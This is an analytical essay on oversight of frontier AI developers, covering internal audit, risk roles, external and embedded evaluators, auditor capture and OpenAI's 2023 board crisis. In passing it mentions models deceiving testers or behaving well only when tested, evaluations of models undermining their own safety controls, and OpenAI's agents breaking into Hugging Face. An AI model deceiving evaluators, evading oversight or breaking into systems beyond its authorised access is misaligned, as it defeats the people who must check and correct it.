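The people who build and sell the product form the first line, and they are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI developer, these are the research and product teams, from project leads up to executives such as the chief technology officer. The second line gives them expertise they lack, and also monitors and challenges how they handle risk. Schuett puts the risk management team here, along with legal and compliance staff, and makes a chief risk officer accountable for the process. Internal audit is the third line. It checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and reports to the board, not to management.

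A safety officer would usually be a monitor in this scheme. An evaluator could be a builder or a monitor, depending on which team they work in. Schuett is wary of simply giving the monitoring to a developer's existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

The model is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed it, though the survey left out people who didn't know the model.

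### One test result, followed through the company

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 10 of 20 simulated cyberattacks. A new model completes seven. The research lead records the result, concludes that the existing safeguards are enough, and sends the file to the risk team.

The risk team asks how the test worked and learns that the model had one attempt at each attack, though a real attacker could try many times. When given ten attempts at each attack, the model completes twelve. The risk team tells the research lead that the model has crossed the threshold, so the lead has to add safeguards before release. The chief risk officer reports the new result to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.

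Internal audit investigates why the first test allowed only one attempt and whether the risk team would normally catch such a mistake, but it doesn't decide whether the model is dangerous. The auditors review eight earlier files and find that in three, the risk team saw only a summary written by the researchers. They advise the board's audit committee to put less trust in those three assessments, and the directors can order new tests.

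A research lead who wanted to hide the danger would have had to get past two other teams, neither of which could have released the AI model alone. But this division of work assigns duties without giving any team a veto, so a developer still has to decide who may stop the release if the research lead refuses to add the safeguards.

### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, starts from the problem that non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive, who leads internal audit, can tell it how far to trust that report.

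He thinks auditors could find safety practices that look sound on paper but don't work. For example, a developer's tests may miss a capability or predict real use badly, and the people who run them may have built the model themselves. The tests may also measure what a model does without revealing why, which would be a serious problem if models learned to deceive their testers. Auditors could also check whether staff follow the safety framework. A promise to pause is expensive to keep, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether anyone is treating the framework as a formality.

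The board would also be better informed. Schuett mentions reports that OpenAI's directors felt Sam Altman had withheld information before they dismissed him in 2023, but he concedes that nobody can tell what an internal audit team would have changed.

Finally, auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports. Auditors are more independent of management than other staff, and because they work inside the company, employees can talk to them without taking secrets outside. This could help at Anthropic, whose policy doesn't specify who investigates a complaint about its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

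Schuett also gives three limits of internal audit, including that it causes friction and can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in that work, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. He counters that rushing can be expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a weak example for safety, because investors were punishing an embarrassing error, and a dangerous model may work perfectly in a demonstration.

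Senior managers can also capture internal audit through informal influence, even when the auditors are independent on paper. The benefits of internal audit depend on the auditors' expertise, and few of them understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training people from both backgrounds, using outside auditors as an additional check, and eventually regulating developers so that the work doesn't depend on their goodwill.

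There is little evidence that any of this reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The research on internal audit alone is a little better. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany compared business units that had been audited with units that had not. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, but their impressions don't show that risk actually fell.

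### Staffing the audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns Schuett's proposal into practical choices. The auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Audits of decision-making are cheap and stay valid for longer, but a company with tidy procedures can still be unsafe. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had documented policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software weaknesses that it had left unpatched.

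Staffing the team with the developer's own employees brings in people who know the company and can see secret material without taking it outside, but the public may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. Employees who move over from a safety team might also audit controls they helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. An outside firm is quick to hire and looks more independent, but the developer has to share sensitive information with it. The firm may also be lenient with a client that buys its consulting services.

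Gomez and colleagues think a developer has the most flexibility when a chief audit executive on its staff brings in outside specialists as needed. The developer can also change this arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

The mixture is meant to make every post less important, but it could make the chief audit executive too powerful. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a developer could restrict its most sensitive material to its own auditors, or even to the chief audit executive alone. That person might then choose the specialists, decide what they see and report the findings to the board. The board could reduce the danger by choosing some of the specialists itself and letting them report to it directly.

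### What auditors see, and how often they look

Auditors normally have unrestricted access to a company's records, staff and systems. At an AI developer, such access could be dangerous, because anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) could run the model without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of information.

| Information | Examples | Security risk | What auditors lose without it |
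|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | A sound audit plan and a serious check of who decides what |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documents, test methods | Moderate | The ability to judge whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, walkthroughs | Medium to high | Evidence of whether staff follow the procedures |
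| Technical | Model weights, logs, raw test results | Highest | Any real check of the model, and much of the check on its systems |

In the invented cyberattack case, the auditors would have learned from procedural documents that the test allowed only one attempt. They would have needed operational records to discover that the risk team often worked from summaries. Neither finding required access to the model's weights, so a developer worried about theft could still allow a useful audit.

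When auditors do need technical material, the company can limit how long they have it, how much they can view and where they can work. If it still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to say they can offer only limited assurance. This matters for capture by management because an executive who can't change the auditors' conclusions may still be able to choose what they see.

Companies typically audit their riskiest activities once a year. But the major AI developers release a new model about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so roughly three models would come out between yearly audits. Audits every three or six months would be more current, but would take a lot of time from the engineers who do the safety work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve these more frequent audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident.

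Auditors can do a rapid review of an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks, which will usually be too slow to settle a dispute over one release. Software can check some controls continuously, such as who has access to an unreleased model, but someone then has to check the software. A sensible plan would probably combine yearly audits of decision-making with continuous checks of access and logs.

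### Who appoints and removes the chief audit executive

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) give the board the power to authorise the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, though senior management may offer its opinion. The board also approves the audit team's mandate, plan and budget, and should meet the chief audit executive at least once a year without management present. If the post falls vacant, the board should appoint an interim replacement.

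Management decides the chief audit executive's pay and reviews their performance. It asks for the board's opinion, but the standards don't require the board's approval. The standards also describe it as leading practice for the chief audit executive to report to the chief executive on administrative matters, which is meant to give the auditor enough standing to challenge other managers.

This arrangement is riskier at an AI developer than at most companies. According to the standards, auditors may lose independence if they examine work run by the executive they report to, but the example given doesn't include the chief executive. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes, shares or delegates the main decisions about risk, so an auditor would be judging the decisions of someone with a say over the auditor's pay. American investment funds have a better rule, which requires the board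 to approve the compliance officer's pay and removal.

The standards also address capture by the holder. Auditors may not use what they learn for personal gain, such as by trading shares or creating a competing product. If the chief audit executive temporarily runs another part of the company, an independent outsider must check that part during the assignment and for twelve months afterwards. However, the standards let a company drop some of the conditions for independence if the chief audit executive, the board and senior management all agree and write down why. An auditor who defers to management could therefore help it remove the protections meant for their successor.

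### The division of work in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI closely follows the three lines model. The code is optional because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce the act's rules for these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

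The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, describes four responsibilities and an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks belongs to the executives who run research, product development or other work that creates them.
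- Support and monitoring belong to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run that work.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, who tells the board or another independent body whether the risk management is adequate. An internal audit team or its equivalent supports this person, with help from outside as appropriate.

Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler arrangements. The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also recognises that one body may both manage a company and supervise its managers, with different people doing each job. An American board with both executive and outside directors could fit this description.

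The monitoring rule would be awkward for developers that give one executive both research and safety roles. If Anthropic counted Jared Kaplan, who has been both its RSO and its chief science officer, as its monitor, it would probably lose the benefit of the presumption. OpenAI would have a similar problem if it made its vice president of research and safety the monitor. Neither company would necessarily break the code, because it could choose another executive or defend a different arrangement.

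The code also requires the board and senior management to check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about a shortage of computing power. Under this rule, the company's leaders would have had to consider whether the team's share was appropriate. But the code sets no minimum for these resources, and it doesn't specify who appoints these people, how long they serve or who may dismiss them, though it lists sufficient independence as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

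### Which developers have divided the work

A developer that follows the code must describe in its safety framework who is responsible for what. It must notify the EU's AI Office of the framework, but it has to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. A company may therefore have a detailed allocation of responsibilities that the public has never seen.

The public frameworks divide some of this work. Anthropic has some specialists write its risk reports and others criticise them, and xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" for separate risks. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves release decisions with the chief executive or a designated person.

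*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. The median score for governance overall was 20%, but a developer that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75%.

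These scores measure written commitments, and some developers have rewritten their frameworks since. Five frameworks gave internal audit at least some role, but those developers may not have anyone doing the job, and others may have an internal auditor for safety whom their frameworks don't mention. When Schuett made his case for internal audit, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team for safety. Microsoft and Alphabet had company-wide internal audit teams, but he thought such teams often neglected AI's risks to society.

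OpenAI and Anthropic will probably need internal auditors as they prepare to go public, since most listed companies have them. A team hired to check the accounts won't examine dangerous capabilities unless the board adds that work to the team's mandate.

### Several people in charge

Dividing the work makes capture by the holder less rewarding. The officer in the invented case who traded an approval for twelve engineers would have much less to offer under the three lines model. A risk officer might promise to ask fewer questions, but the research lead would still be responsible for the model, and an auditor might later read the file. The auditor could also sell a mild report, but a manager would value that less than permission to release.

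Schuett quotes critics of the model who object that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A researcher may test less carefully because the risk team will check the work, and the risk team may rely on the auditors to catch what it misses. The monitors may also fail to notice that they see only what the builders choose to show them.

Schuett replies that the model is meant to prevent this confusion by giving each task to a named person. He advises against splitting responsibility for AI risk between executives, since that can dilute it, and wants auditors to look for risks that nobody is managing. For catastrophic risks, he would accept some duplicated work to avoid a gap. This is reasonable if the company does name one person for each task. Dividing the work by subject, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness team's work, can help with expertise, but it doesn't give anyone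 else the job of checking each leader's conclusions.

The objection that everyone still depends on the same chief executive is harder to answer. The builders and the monitors both belong to management, and the chief executive often influences the auditors' pay. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of the three groups has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous result, independently of the others. All three will then miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that the chief executive pressures all three into silence, the chance of failure rises to about 10.7%.

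Adding a fourth group under the same chief executive would reduce this risk only to about 10.1%. If the chief executive could no longer influence the auditors, three groups would reduce it to about 2.7%. A developer with limited money should therefore make its auditors independent before it hires another team of monitors.

Supporters of the model already propose some of this independence. Schuett would have the chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and internal audit report directly to the audit committee. He accepts that auditors in other industries often arrive too late or side with management, but blames how companies set up and staff their teams rather than the model. That may be right, but if supporters can attribute almost any failure to poor implementation, the model is hard to test.

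## The case for evaluators and auditors outside the company

Someone at another organisation can judge an AI model without depending on the developer's chief executive for a salary or promotion. Supporters of outside review think this solves the main problem with dividing the work internally. But outsiders still need the developer to give them access, and often money or computing power too.

### What outsiders can offer

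The public can't check most of a developer's safety claims, because the evidence includes trade secrets and details that would help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more won't solve this, since many details should stay confidential and need expert interpretation. An outside expert can study the evidence in private and publish a conclusion. A safety officer could do the same, but readers have less reason to trust someone whose employer wants to sell the model.

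Outsiders may also notice what insiders miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one of the company's reasons for using outside testers. An evaluator who works with several developers can see when one tests less thoroughly than the others, which a safety officer at a single company would find hard to judge.

The clearest example of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In May 2026 it published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic's own staff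 may have raised the same points, but outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

### How a client captures an auditor

A developer can capture an outside evaluator without bribery because it chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator sees, often pays for the work, and can pick someone else next time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post. The disclosure was useful, but readers still couldn't tell what the team would have refused to approve.

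As with a safety officer's deferred pay, the expected penalty has to outweigh the temptation. Let *V* be what the client is worth to the evaluator in future, and let *d* be how much an adverse report raises the chance of losing that client. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and *P* the penalty for it. Honesty pays if

*qP* ≥ *dV*.

Suppose a client is worth $4 million and an adverse report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the evaluator $2 million on average. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty for dishonesty has to be at least $20 million to offset that, which would bankrupt most small evaluators. If the client can't choose its evaluator and an adverse report raises the chance of losing it by only 5 points, a penalty of $2 million is enough.

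*V* can be access instead of money. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but a company could still pressure an evaluator by threatening to withdraw this access, which would leave it with much less to study.

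### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this pressure comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

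The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then repeated the readings at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been more accurate also earned more.

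Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most.

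The fall in pollution matters as much as the honest reports. The plants apparently cleaned up because they expected the regulator to learn the truth and act on it. An honest report about an AI model may have less effect if nobody who reads it can penalise the developer.

AI developers could copy the central fund quite easily. They would pay into it according to their revenue or computing power, and an independent body would pay the evaluators. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and several of them already work with the developers they would evaluate. The body could still exclude those with a conflict of interest and choose at random from the rest. Developers would object to sharing their secrets with an evaluator they hadn't chosen. Dye factory owners had less reason to fear exposing secrets to an auditor who measured smoke.

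Rechecking works best for facts. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model completes a cyberattack, or read a sample of the same transcripts. Repetition can't verify a judgement about whether AI will soon automate research, because two honest experts may disagree. A penalty for every disagreement would teach evaluators to copy each other.

The experiment also introduced most of its changes together, so its results don't show which one a developer should adopt first. Rechecking the work of an evaluator whom the client can still dismiss might achieve much less than all the changes did together.

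### The design in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of private auditors, some of them nonprofits, who would verify developers' claims and compare their practices with recognised standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including internal use of models, computer security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as products on sale, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it.

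The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, the best that current practice achieves, as the minimum for all frontier developers, and say the most advanced developers should reach the second soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet.

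Several of the proposed rules for outside auditors deal directly with capture. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to the company, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or from an auditor to a developer. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions, and the full report would go to the board. Auditors could set their own criteria instead of only confirming the tests the company had picked.

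Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It would be a nonprofit whose standards needed government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would raise both *q* and *P* in the formula and give the evaluators' reports an expert reader other than the client.

The proposal is weakest on how auditors are paid. Its summary calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, which implies that the main problem in Gujarat is still unsolved. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits. Their experience is a good reason to listen to them, but they are unlikely to argue that evaluators are unnecessary.

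### Anthropic's rules for external reviewers

Anthropic already has written rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example because a model behaves well only while it is being trained or tested. They must also have reasons to be candid. For example, a reviewer should not be a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

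Because of the word "entirely", the example doesn't cover a reviewer that earns 80% of its income from AI developers, even though such a reviewer would be reluctant to offend them. The ban on financial interests and close personal relationships is much clearer, because somebody can check whether a reviewer owns shares or is married to an employee.

Anthropic must consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) when choosing reviewers. This is better than leaving the choice to the chief executive, but management can still decide which names the trustees see. The policy doesn't require the LTBT's approval to stop using a reviewer, so the company could leave a critic out of the next review without formally removing them.

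Reviewers have good terms once they start. They see the report with only the cuts required by law or needed to protect Anthropic's legal rights, and together they must cover every section. They assess the report's evidence and reasoning, as well as the cuts made for the public version. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

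But Anthropic has to commission a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic itself decides which models qualify. A model qualifies only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped double the pace of progress.

Under that definition, a model could help build a biological weapon and the report on it would still need no outside review, as long as the model could not replace Anthropic's researchers. The LTBT can close this gap because it may request a review of any report, though the review can be private. Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require, and METR's criticism in May shows that these can be frank. However, Anthropic can stop inviting them.

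The timing also favours management. The chief executive and the RSO normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the LTBT, and reviewers receive it within a week of those two bodies. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the LTBT consider the report, but for now an outside reviewer is more likely to criticise a decision than to change it.

### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic

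On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same, with "employee-like access". Until then, evaluators had mostly tested models from outside, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that an evaluator inside the company can study risks that depend on how it uses and controls its own models. The paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate problems.

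The two companies first negotiated over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that both companies had sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Amodei had said the previous month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without such control. Anthropic replied that the sources' account didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

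By mid-October, Anthropic had come close to keeping its promise, at least with one evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the six-member team has company hardware and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require cuts within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those cuts without revealing what was removed.

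Anthropic is developing three tiers of rights for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier with the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to cuts they may dispute.

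Anthropic can reasonably make new evaluators earn more access, since it can't know at first how well they protect secrets. But Anthropic also decides who gets that access, so an evaluator in the lowest tier who writes a harsh first report depends on the company they criticized to move up.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank examiner works for the government, so a bank that dislikes its examiner can't invite another organisation to send a friendlier one.

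### The embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three test or study AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their terms differ widely.

Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safety controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. Under the publication terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms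 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and decides on any request for more access. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, but the public report can't include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because internal models may be the most capable ones, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company had sold anyone access to them.

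METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the study is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Goodfire's work sounds closer to consulting than to an audit, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

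| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exceptions | Its findings, with narrow cuts that it may dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, without confidential material |
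| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and their results | A report on released models only |

Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms. OpenAI replied that standards for this work don't exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with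 the assessors.

The approved list is the most worrying restriction for a safety role. A concerned engineer will often know which test an assessor should look at, but may hesitate to say so if management will join the conversation. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now be more careful about talking to evaluators.

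thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could find that a test for deception is excellent without learning whether anyone delayed a release after a model failed it.

### Who pays, and who can end the work

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR also refuses compensation for its evaluations. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, while the nonprofits it was discussing pilots with would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

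Accenture is the hardest case to defend. Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in charge of the work. But the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation fee by embarrassing Anthropic, so *V* is large, and the firm would be better suited to advising Anthropic than to evaluating it.

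Philanthropy is only a partial solution to funding outside evaluators. Donors can have their own views about AI, and a charity that depends on one donor has reason to please that donor, much as a paid auditor has reason to please its client. Donors will also support only so many evaluators as the work grows. A levy on developers, paid into a fund they don't control, would be more dependable.

Most of these arrangements make it easy to end an evaluator's work. Transluce's published terms let it take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but they don't specify who may end the pilot early. The assessments last six weeks and four months, so OpenAI would seldom need to end one early and could instead decline to arrange another. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled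 the details.

A longer contract would help an evaluator, just as a fixed term helps a safety officer. A developer could appoint an evaluator for two or three years, allow only independent directors to end the contract early, and require them to publish their reasons. The evaluator should also keep the right to publish a final report after dismissal. Otherwise a developer that expected bad findings could suppress them by dismissing the evaluator a week before the report was due.

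### Voluntary accords and audit laws

In late September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC noted that it was still unclear who would fund these outsiders, what they would see and whom they would report to.

The word "or" makes the pledge easy to meet, because an evaluator may test just one ability of one model, while an auditor would normally check the company against a standard. ITPro reported that OpenAI described its four assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord, but none of them is an audit of the company. A developer could make the same claim even if its evaluator were as closely tied to it as Accenture is to Anthropic.

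Legislators have considered stronger arrangements. In its early form, California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had some protection from lawsuits over injury or property damage. This gives developers a reason to accept inspection without forcing them to. But if developers can choose their certifier, each certifier has a reason to be the easiest to satisfy. The attorney general's power to withdraw licences would outweigh that reason only if somebody rechecked the certifiers' work.

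Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with the state and let members of the public report misconduct by anyone enrolled. This would have made it easier to catch an auditor who sold favourable reports. It would have done less for an honest auditor whose client was about to replace them, because companies would still have chosen their own auditors.

The two bills and the accord therefore don't include the main change made in Gujarat. A law closer to it would require each frontier developer to be audited, let a public body assign the auditor from an accredited list, and collect the fee from the developer in advance. It would also need to name an authority that can act on the auditor's report, since even an honest auditor can't make a developer act on it.

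### When the outsider captures the role

An evaluator with rare access, like a safety officer, has something valuable to keep or trade. Reuters reported that both companies worried embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from assessing two developers at once. Anthropic keeps the METR team's work separate even from METR researchers who cooperate with the company on other projects.

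Having a minder accompany outside evaluators is a poor way to protect a company's secrets, because employees won't speak freely in front of the minder. A strict ban on working for two developers would also prevent the comparisons that make outsiders useful. The evaluators' organisation could instead send a different team to each company and make a binding promise of confidentiality, which would protect secrets while interfering less with the evaluation.

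Access can also depend on a personal relationship. If an evaluator gets answers because a former colleague at the developer trusts them, the evaluator's employer can't easily replace them, and the evaluator has a reason not to upset that colleague. Anthropic's ban on close personal relationships wouldn't cover an ordinary friendship. A better protection is to write the access rights into the contract, so that they belong to whoever does the job. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which makes private favours a little easier to spot.

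The prospect of a job at a developer can also influence outside evaluators. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, while Balesni was at Apollo Research and Korbak at the British government's AI Security Institute. Both organisations had tested OpenAI's models before the two men joined the company. Nothing suggests that either went easy on OpenAI, and their later dismissals hardly suggest that they were compliant. But few people have these skills and developers pay far more than nonprofits do, so many evaluators must wonder whether they will one day apply to the company they are testing.

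A waiting period would weaken this temptation, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cool-off periods and conflict disclosures. The waiting period should cover the organisation as well as its staff. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire, to its credit, declined. An evaluator whose owners might sell to the client has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if each of its researchers would turn down a job there. A developer and its evaluator could agree not to discuss a purchase during an assessment or for a year afterwards.

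## Whether a board or trust can back the role

Most of these designs depend on a body above the chief executive. A protected safety officer needs directors who will refuse to fire the officer, and internal auditors need directors who will act on bad news. Transluce can take a dispute over access at OpenAI to a committee of the nonprofit's board. If the chief executive can outlast or replace these directors, all the protections fail together.

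### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

Few boards have had more formal power over a chief executive than OpenAI's did in 2023. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

On 17 November, four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Sam Altman. In their announcement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave almost no details.

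Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Three days after the dismissal, it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. By the night of 21 November, Altman had agreed to return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

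No court or shareholder overruled the directors. They had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person, and an AI developer is worth very little without its researchers.

Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 was a poor test of whether staff will put profit above safety, because the directors never named a danger. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, a director at the time, has since said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which suggests that the directors also lacked the information to identify a danger. More of the staff might have supported a board that stopped one release and explained which test the model had failed.

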